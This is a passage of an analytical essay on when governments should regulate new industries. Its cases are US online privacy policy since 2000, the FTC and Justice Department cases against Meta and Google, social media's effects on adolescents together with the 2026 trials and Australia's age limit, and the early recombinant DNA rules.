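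The more demanding survey of February and March 2000 covered 335 randomly chosen sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. One team looked for data collection and printed every privacy statement it found. Another checked whether outside companies were placing cookies, small files that let a company recognise a browser when it returns. A third scored the statements against four principles: notice of what a site collects, choice about further uses, access to one's own data, and security.

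| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any privacy disclosure, random sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Any privacy disclosure, busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Full privacy policy, random sample | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| All four principles at least partly addressed, random sample | not reported | 10% | 20% |
| All four principles at least partly addressed, busiest sites | not reported | 22% | 42% |

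The 1999 figures come from surveys by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University. Part of the jump after 1998 may be due to sampling, because the later random samples included only heavily visited sites. Still, disclosure clearly spread without a general law.

In *Privacy Online* (2000), Federal Trade Commission staff judged the quality of these disclosures generously. A site earned credit for "access" if it let people update an email address, no matter what else it held about them. The staff also scored what sites promised and could not check what they did. Even so, four fifths of the randomly sampled sites that collected identifying information fell short.

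The findings on cookies mattered most later. Outside companies tried to place cookies at 57 percent of the sites in the random sample and 78 percent of the busiest sites. Of these sites, only 22 percent in the random sample and 51 percent in the busiest group told their visitors. Most of the cookies came from advertising networks that profiled people across sites.

### A divided recommendation

In May 2000 three of the five commissioners concluded that self-regulation had fallen short. They asked Congress to require consumer websites to follow all four practices and to let an agency write the detailed rules.

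*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed", partly for its arithmetic. The 1999 and 2000 surveys had used different definitions, and on the most comparable scoring, the share of sites addressing all four principles had risen from 10 to 25 percent in the random sample and from 22 to 57 percent among the busiest sites. Swindle also objected that the majority had not estimated what a law would cost. One lawyer put the annual cost of complying with the new children's law at $60,000 to $100,000 per client, and some small sites had already stopped serving children.

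The objection about costs is a good one, but the evidence of benefits was also incomplete. The FTC had measured how often sites made privacy disclosures, not how much harm consumers suffered. It relied on opinion polls and an estimate that privacy fears had cost online shops up to $2.8 billion in 1999. Online retailing later grew enormously without the law, so the warning that commerce would stall was at best exaggerated.

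Thomas Leary, whose partial dissent the Federal Trade Commission (2000) published alongside the report, made a better argument for acting early. He argued that a shopper who regrets a purchase usually loses no more than its price, whereas personal information that has spread "cannot be retrieved". If the spread of data is the irreversible step, option value favours an early rule. Leary wanted a modest rule, close to an information duty, that would require firms to give clear notice of their practices, offline as well as online, and leave the rest to consumers. Counting Leary, four of the five commissioners supported at least mandatory notice, but Congress enacted neither his proposal nor the majority's.

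In July the Commission issued another report on profiling by advertising networks and again recommended legislation. Swindle (2000) dissented again and asked why the industry's new self-regulatory principles should not be tried first.

### The reversal

Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in June 2001, under President Bush. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable online privacy law. He promised 50 percent more resources for privacy, stricter enforcement of existing laws and a national list of people telemarketers could not call. The FTC opened that list in 2003.

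The survey evidence had not improved for the industry between May 2000 and October 2001, but the chairman had changed, internet growth had slowed, and a related rule had produced some new evidence. A 1999 law had required financial firms to send privacy notices to their customers, and Muris described the result as "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". This evidence came from a rule in operation, and waiting could not have supplied it. It was a fair argument against mandatory notice, but a much weaker one against limits on what firms could do with the data.

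Muris spoke only for himself. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reported that some fellow commissioners and privacy groups objected, pointing out that the policy would penalise firms that had already adopted fair practices. The FTC could prosecute a company for breaking its privacy promises but generally had no power to make it promise anything, so a website was safest with a vague privacy policy.

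Early evidence seemed to support waiting. When the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a market-oriented think tank, repeated the survey for a report published in 2002, the share of the busiest sites with third-party cookies had fallen from 78 to 48 percent. But online advertising was in a slump at the time. The advertising networks' self-regulatory body shrank as the threat of legislation receded, and by 2003 it had two members, according to the World Privacy Forum.

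### Tracking becomes the normal business model

American companies spent $267 million on internet advertising in 1996 and $4.6 billion in 1999. In 2024 they spent about $259 billion, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's trade body. Some of this advertising does not depend on tracking, since search ads can be matched to the query, but tracking across sites became routine. Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton measured a million websites in 2016 and found that Google, Facebook and Twitter were the only outside companies present on more than a tenth of them.

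It is less clear how locked in the practice became. In 2021 Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Facebook's parent company expected to lose about $10 billion of revenue in 2022 as a result, but the advertising industry survived. Congress had not attempted such a change in twenty years, but Apple, which controlled the devices, made it with one software update. This suggests that the practice remained technically reversible.

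Google had more trouble when it tried to stop its Chrome browser from accepting third-party cookies, a plan it announced in 2020. Britain's competition authority intervened because smaller advertising firms depended on those cookies, while Google had plenty of its own data. Google postponed the plan repeatedly and then gave it up. By then, ending the practice abruptly would have hurt the dominant firm's competitors, a harm that a rule in 2000 would have largely avoided.

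By late 2026 Congress still had not passed a general commercial privacy law. The closest attempt, in 2022, cleared a House committee 53 to 2 but never reached a vote of the full House. California had passed its own law in 2018, and the state's representatives objected to a weaker federal law that would override it. About twenty states now have general privacy laws. The federal delay has therefore given Congress a second set of interests to satisfy, because a national law now has to displace protections that people already have.

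The FTC still relies on enforcement against individual companies, and even that is disputed. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for Meta, Facebook's parent company, has told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement.

### What light rules bought, and what Europe's rule cost

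Defenders of the American approach can point out that the Framework correctly forecast tens of billions of dollars in online commerce by the turn of the century. Estimates of online retail sales in 1999 ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion. The United States also produced most of the world's largest internet companies. Light privacy rules can explain only part of this success, though, because American firms also had a huge single-language market, abundant venture capital and a separate law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

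Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker provide more direct evidence in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011). They compared banner advertisements in Europe before and after European countries restricted the use of data, using advertisements elsewhere as the control. The European advertisements lost about 65 percent of their effect on people's stated intention to buy. Since advertising pays for free websites, this loss is a real cost of the restrictions.

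Economists could study a larger natural experiment when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires firms to have a legal basis, often consent, for using personal data. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimate that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

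In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology firms that served them. A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer of these firms for European visitors, so tracking had fallen. But concentration among the firms rose by 17 percent, and most of the gain went to Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though they lasted among advertising firms.

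People also used the choice the law gave them. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied an online travel intermediary and found that the number of cookies it observed fell by about 12.5 percent as privacy-conscious visitors opted out. The remaining visitors were easier to track over time and more valuable to advertisers.

These studies are the best evidence in the privacy case, and they were possible only because a rule took effect. They show that a broad data law can reduce the number of small firms and, at least for a time, help the largest. They don't measure the value of the privacy people gained. Google and Facebook already dominated online advertising when the rule took effect, so the studies are a poor guide to how a law would have affected the industry in 2000, when it had no giants. America's advertising market became highly concentrated without any such law.

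Europe's online privacy rules have been slow to correct. Cookie banners go back to a 2009 amendment, and people have complained about them for nearly as long, but the European Commission did not propose simplifying the cookie rules, along with parts of the GDPR, until November 2025. A mistaken American law might well have lasted as long.

### Instagram: approve now, review later

In April 2012 Facebook announced that it would buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, for $1 billion. The FTC investigated and closed the case that August without objecting. In its letter, the agency used its customary wording to reserve the right to act later. Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, also without a challenge from the FTC.

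To block Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, regulators would have had to predict that the app would grow into a rival. Instagram had almost no revenue, and nobody could prove that this would happen. Waiting could not settle the question, because after the purchase nobody could observe how Instagram would have grown as an independent company. It grew enormously under Facebook, which is consistent both with Facebook having developed it well and with Facebook having bought its most dangerous competitor.

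The FTC did not need to wait for some of its evidence. When it finally sued in December 2020, it quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". The delay did add a record of Facebook's continued dominance.

They also made a remedy harder. Keeping Instagram, a company of 13 people, separate from Facebook would have been easy before the sale went through. By 2020 Instagram had more than a billion users and shared its advertising system with Facebook. Ottaviani and Wickelgren model this situation, in which a regulator approves first and the approval then becomes harder to undo.

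### How the market changed before the judgment

The FTC's case depended on a market it called "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Besides Facebook and Instagram, the FTC included only Snapchat and MeWe, a very small app, in this market. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not supported its claim about Facebook's market share, and let a revised one proceed in 2022. In 2024 he let most of the case go to trial but warned of "hard questions" about whether the claims would hold up, as JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* recounts. A six-week trial followed in the spring of 2025.

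On 18 November 2025 Boasberg ruled for Meta. His opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), largely describes how the products changed. Americans now spend only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. They spend most of their time on both apps watching videos, many of them short clips that an algorithm selects from strangers' posts. People increasingly use private messages to share things with friends.

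Boasberg attributed this to several developments, including better phones and cheaper mobile data. The share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 91 percent by 2024. TikTok, which chooses videos by a user's interests and makes little use of friendships, arrived in the United States in 2018 and had over 170 million monthly American users by early 2025. Facebook added its own short videos, Reels, in 2021.

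The court also had evidence that no regulator could have collected in 2012. India had banned TikTok, Meta's apps had suffered a long outage in 2021, and an expert for Meta had paid people to use its apps less. When people lost access to Facebook and Instagram, they turned in large numbers to TikTok and YouTube, and when they lost access to those apps, they turned to Facebook and Instagram. Once the judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

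Timing decided the case because the FTC sued under a statute that lets it seek an injunction against a firm that is violating the law or about to do so. As Sullivan & Cromwell explain, the FTC therefore had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of whether it held one when it bought the two companies. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes Boasberg's concession that apps for friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2012, in 2014 or even in 2020. If so, the FTC might have won an earlier trial with much the same evidence.

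Defenders of waiting can plausibly call this a success for the years after 2018. They can argue that competition arrived without a break-up, and that splitting the company in 2015 would have taken great effort to fix a problem TikTok was about to solve. But that competition came too late for people who may have had fewer choices, more advertising or less privacy in earlier years, and a ruling about 2025 could not establish whether they had.

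Suppose, for illustration, that such a market has a 10 percent chance each year of changing enough to make the existing evidence useless in court. The evidence then has a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 5) of still being usable after the five years between the lawsuit and the judgment, and a 25 percent chance after the thirteen years between the purchase and the judgment. In the model of the two mistakes, this risk lowers r, the chance that government can act on what it learned, even if no firm lobbies and no user resists.

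The privacy surveys stayed relevant for longer. A regulator reading the 2000 figures on undisclosed tracking ten years later would still have recognised the practice. Evidence about how firms treat their customers can stay useful for as long as the practice continues, whereas evidence about market power can become outdated when a firm's rivals change.

In *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), the law firm Skadden suggests that technology companies under investigation prepare evidence that "backward-looking market shares" do not predict future competition. The FTC has appealed, and MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta is again relying on how little of its users' feeds comes from friends. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the agency was still trying to have its case reinstated in October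 2026.

### Google search: a monopoly proved, a remedy overtaken

The government did better against Google. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* notes that two federal judges have found that the company illegally monopolised markets, one in search and one in advertising. The Justice Department filed the search case in October 2020, seven weeks before the FTC sued Facebook. The case went to trial in 2023, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. Google was still making them when the case went to trial, so the government did not have to go back to a decision made a decade earlier.

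The market changed between the verdict and the remedy. Chatbots hardly figured as competitors to search engines at the 2023 trial, but they were a central subject at the remedies hearing in the spring of 2025, where Eddy Cue of Apple testified that searches in its Safari browser had fallen for the first time. In his opinion of 2 September 2025, Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" and compared predicting the market to looking into a crystal ball.

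The Justice Department had asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Judge Mehta refused both requests, but he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and banned exclusive distribution contracts. The new technology made the remedy milder in some respects and wider in another, since the ban also covers Google's Gemini chatbot. A remedy based only on the 2023 evidence would have left out Gemini, through which Google might extend its dominance.

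Mehta's restraint was only partly due to chatbots. He also expected that ending the payments would seriously harm the companies that receive them, including browser makers such as Mozilla, which depends on Google for most of its income. This is a clear case of entrenchment, because the payments had helped keep competitors out and, after so many years, other companies could not easily do without them.

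Both sides have appealed. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the government filed its complaint.

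## Social media and young people: who held the evidence

FTC staff could measure how websites handled privacy simply by visiting them. Finding out whether a platform makes teenagers depressed is much harder, because it requires measurements of how each user felt and records of what that user saw, which the platforms hold. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in September 2006. For most of the next twenty years, US law put hardly any limits on how a platform could design its product for teenagers. That wait produced an academic dispute that continues today. Most of what the companies knew came out through a leak in 2021 and later lawsuits.

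### Why the studies disagree

Most research on the question compares how much teenagers say they use social media with how they say they feel. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran thousands of defensible analyses on surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected in 2022 that this figure averages girls with boys and social media with television. They found associations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for girls and social media alone.

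Neither figure shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that young people who already have problems spend more time online, which would produce the same correlation. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that published research did not show that social media causes population-wide changes in adolescent health.

Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to affect whole populations. They think the debate has confused two questions. The first, the "product safety question", is whether ordinary use is reasonably safe for a child, and they offer seven lines of evidence that it isn't. The second is whether social media caused the rise in adolescent mental illness that began in the early 2010s. They think it did, but this is much harder to prove, and a regulator doesn't need to settle it before acting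 on the first question.

A small average effect can still matter. Suppose 10 percent of teenagers are above the threshold for a depression diagnosis, and social media worsens everyone's mood by 0.1 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ). The share above the threshold would then rise to almost 12 percent. Among some 25 million American teenagers, that would be more than 450,000 additional cases.

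Experiments do find average effects of about that size. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied Facebook's opening to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. They compared students whose college already had Facebook with students whose college was still waiting, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The comparison was possible only because the company expanded slowly, which left a group without access until Facebook opened to everybody.

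Later experiments paid people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Academics and Meta ran a larger experiment, with about 35,000 users, before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and doing the same with Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram gain came mostly from women under 25. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in a 2024 review and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. Rausch and Haidt replied that his review included very short experiments, in which people may simply have been missing their phones.

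On balance, the experiments point to a small average harm. But the participants in the best experiments were adults or college students, so the evidence is weakest for children under 16, the group that new laws are meant to protect. Paying one person to leave a platform also doesn't show what would happen if all of that person's friends left.

### What the companies had measured

A platform can study these questions far more cheaply than a university, because it can change a feature for a million randomly chosen users and measure the effect.

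In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook answered that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That was a fair objection to the headline number, and teenagers' own accounts of what causes their feelings are weak evidence anyway. The leak mattered more for showing that the company had research that nobody outside could check.

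The Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) compares Meta's leaked studies with the gaps that the US Surgeon General had identified in the public evidence, and lists 70 recommendations from the studies. Meta's staff had therefore been studying questions that the Surgeon General still described as open.

From late 2019, Meta tested Project Daisy, an internal plan to hide the number of "likes" on posts. Research had linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls. According to evidence that state attorneys general presented, Meta estimated that hiding the counts would cost it 1 percent of its advertising revenue, and then chose not to hide them by default. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*.

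Project Mercury was more like the academic experiments. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people deactivated their accounts. After a week without Facebook, people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the public learned of it only from court documents, according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People who know they are in such an experiment may well report what they think the researchers expect. The published deactivation studies have the same weakness, but outsiders can judge them. A regulator would have been wrong to take Meta's silence on the subject as reassuring.

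The 2021 leak then reduced the supply of evidence. A company has good reason not to commission studies that it expects to appear in a lawsuit, and Platformer reports that Meta drastically cut internal research and data sharing after the leak.

Outside researchers were also losing access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists used to track how public posts spread. Meta offered a replacement but put tighter limits on who could use it. These closures did more damage to research on politics and misinformation than to research on adolescents. CrowdTangle covered public posts, so it could not show what an adolescent saw in a private feed or how long they looked at it.

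### How immunity from lawsuits keeps documents private

Lawsuits could have brought this research out earlier, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stopped many of them at the start. Under the section, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and it is also protected when it removes material in good faith. Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company that moderated nothing would have been safer from liability. Section 230 removed this incentive not to moderate and let small forums exist without a lawyer reading every message, a large benefit that has to be weighed against the law's harms.

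Section 230 affects evidence because of the order of events in an American civil case. After a plaintiff files a complaint, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law allows the case. If Section 230 applies, the case generally ends there. The case reaches full discovery only if it survives this stage. In discovery, each side must hand over documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. Immunity therefore protects a company from having to hand over its documents as well as from paying damages. In the model of the two mistakes above, immunity lowers *q*, the chance that waiting reveals the harm.

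Plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over the product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. Lawyers for young people made the same argument about infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and in 2023 judges let large parts of their cases go ahead. On 10 April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not block the state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Congress had not amended the section to allow these claims, and judges narrowed it case by case, some 25 years after it became law.

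### The 2026 trials

The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman who had used the platforms since childhood. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) report that both companies appealed in July.

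A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August a judge there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to cap use by anyone under 18 at 90 hours a month.

The largest case ended without a verdict. A coalition of states began investigating Meta after the 2021 newspaper reports and sued in October 2023. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled eight days later. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. PPC Land added up the payments in the signed documents and found that they total between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years, less than the $18 billion Meta announced.

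In that short trial, George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's teenage well-being team, testified that only 0.165 percent of teenagers switched on a feature that prompted them to take a break. His manager told him not to worry, because the team "exists partially to protect the company" against coming lawsuits. The states' complaint cites an internal report to Mark Zuckerberg about four million Instagram users under 13, whose data the company could not legally collect without a parent's permission. Platformer's writer had expected the case to fail until he read the unredacted complaint.

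This is good evidence of what Meta knew and how it made decisions, but weaker evidence on the scientific dispute. A civil jury decides whether a company's negligence probably contributed to one person's injuries, and that person's lawyers choose the case. A legislator can therefore learn little from the verdict about how many teenagers the platforms harm, or by how much.

Settlements also limit how much evidence becomes public. Before the second Los Angeles trial, two teenagers settled with TikTok and YouTube. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other during jury selection. Snap then settled as well, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), so no jury decided the case. The first school district chosen for trial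 also settled with all the companies. A settlement pays the plaintiff and often spares everyone years of appeals, but documents not yet shown in open court may stay sealed.

Under the states' agreement, an independent auditor can demand raw data, internal documents and communications from Meta, and must publish a summary of each final report. But the auditor checks whether Meta carries out its promises, such as the default two-hour daily limit for teenagers, not whether teenagers feel better as a result. Meta also announced that it would set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement, so the states could not enforce it as a term.

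### Europe's right of access for researchers

The European Union tried to get the data without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, applies to services with at least 45 million users in the EU. In *Finally, Access*, Ohme and Seiling (2026) describe two ways for researchers to get data under Article 40. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, but they need a regulator's approval for non-public data, such as logs of what users saw.

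A researcher who wants non-public data has to show that the project concerns a "systemic risk" in the EU, a category that includes risks to minors and to mental health. A national regulator checks the request, the researcher's independence and the arrangements for keeping the data safe, then sends the platform a formal demand. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. Most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so much of the work falls to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

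The process opened in October 2025, three years after the law passed. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 but none had obtained any data. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how their own request was rejected and offer advice to later applicants. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, lists inconsistent application forms, stalling by platforms and poor-quality data in the first year of the separate route to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

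Seven months is too short a trial to call Article 40 a failure. It could eventually let researchers link what adolescents saw with health surveys, which nobody outside the companies has been able to do on a large scale. But even if it works well, it will mostly supply better observational data, because it doesn't let researchers make a platform run an experiment. The Commission also has its own powers to demand documents, and Article 40 had contributed very little by July 2026, when the Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the law through addictive design.

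### Australia's age limit

Australia went furthest, passing a law in November 2024 that set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parliament passed it about a week after the government introduced the bill, and the limit took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from holding accounts, and parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. Platforms that break the law face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

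In July 2026 the online safety regulator, eSafety, published the first results of a two-year study. The figures below are from Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

| Australians under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

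Most children who had accounts before the ban still had them in March or had opened new ones. eSafety blamed weak age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The government plans to double the maximum fine.

Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle found much the same when they followed 408 adolescents from before the law to three months after. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent reported using a fake account, and only about two thirds had encountered an age check, often just a question about their age. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited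 impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change so far in children's use of AI chatbots, despite fears that they might turn to them instead.

These results measure compliance and do not yet cover mental health. An age limit is in principle a good experiment, because researchers can compare children just under 16 with those just over it, but weak enforcement shrinks the difference between the two groups. Suppose giving up social media improves a child's mood by 0.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the experiments above found. If ten in a hundred children give it up, the average improves by only 0.01. A simple comparison would need about 157,000 children in each group to detect that difference reliably. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) puts eSafety's sample at a little over 4,000. Following the same children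 over time helps, but not nearly enough. If the companies comply as poorly as they did in the first three months, the study could easily find no effect on mental health even if leaving social media benefits children.

Australia's law requires an independent review within two years of taking effect, and the age limit would be easy to lift, since a 15-year-old could open an account the next day. But Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved towards similar laws without waiting for the results. Once a dozen countries have an age limit and firms have built age checks for it, disappointing results in Australia may not persuade any of the others to repeal theirs.

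### How firmly the platforms were locked in

Governments could still regulate social media in 2020, despite the industry's size. Australia took a week to legislate against some of the richest companies in the world, and Meta agreed to hide like counts and block teenagers' overnight access within months of settling. Meta's changes involve software settings, and Project Daisy suggests that one of them would have cost about 1 percent of advertising revenue, so neither technical difficulty nor prohibitive cost explains why they came so late.

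The obstacles were partly political and partly competitive. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have given platforms a duty of care towards minors, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Meta's two-hour limit lasts five years, and extends to ten only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent terms. The competitive problem is real, because a teenager whose time on Instagram runs out can open TikTok, though Meta also has an obvious interest in saying that it cannot act alone. A law that binds all the companies removes that problem, and Congress could have passed one at any time.

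Users are more locked in than the companies' software. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if everyone else stayed. But the students would have paid $28 and $10 respectively to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many were using a product they would have preferred not to exist, because leaving alone meant missing what their friends were doing. This comes close to the lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare, in which people know of a better outcome but cannot reach it. It also helps explain poor compliance with Australia's ban, because a child whose friends have all kept their accounts has a strong reason to get round it.

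An early rule also became locked in. The children's privacy law of 1998 covers only children under 13, so platforms found it easiest to set 13 as their minimum age. Legislators had chosen that age for a law about data collection, before social media existed, and it remained the standard almost everywhere for more than 25 years.

Late action has been possible, but it mostly helps children who are still growing up. Someone who joined Facebook at 13 in 2006 turned 33 in 2026, the year of the first verdict. If the platforms harmed that generation, a court can award some of its members money, but new time limits and age checks would come too late to protect them as teenagers.

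## Recombinant DNA research, 1974 to the early 1980s: strict rules relaxed as evidence came in

The scientists who had developed recombinant DNA techniques asked for restrictions before anyone had been hurt, whereas governments let social media spread for years before they knew much about the harm. The US government adopted strict rules on recombinant DNA within two years and had lifted or eased most of them by 1982. This is probably the best-known case of officials correcting an early rule as they learned more. But the first correction took two and a half years, and some of the evidence for it was older than the rules.

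### What the scientists feared

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Talbot describes the usual method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher removes a loop, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with cut DNA from another species, such as a frog. Some loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The added DNA is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own. The bacteria can produce large quantities of a gene for study, and sometimes of the protein it codes for, such as human insulin.

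In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that if the hybrid got into *E. coli* and the bacteria escaped, people might end up carrying a tumour virus in their intestines. Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

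By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier, and scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy chose Berg to lead the work. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread widely. The signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and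 Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed it.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Fredrickson points out that the experiments that looked most dangerous were also the ones that would show whether the danger was real. Fisher and Hanemann described this kind of learning as "dependent".

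The conference settled on containment, which let scientists do experiments while making it unlikely that organisms would escape. Physical containment meant safety cabinets, filters and airlocks. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting, meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, starting with stricter protection and adjusting it as the estimates changed. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

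Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The previous evening, lawyers had spoken to the participants about legal liability. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks the participants accepted limits because they feared harsher federal regulation.

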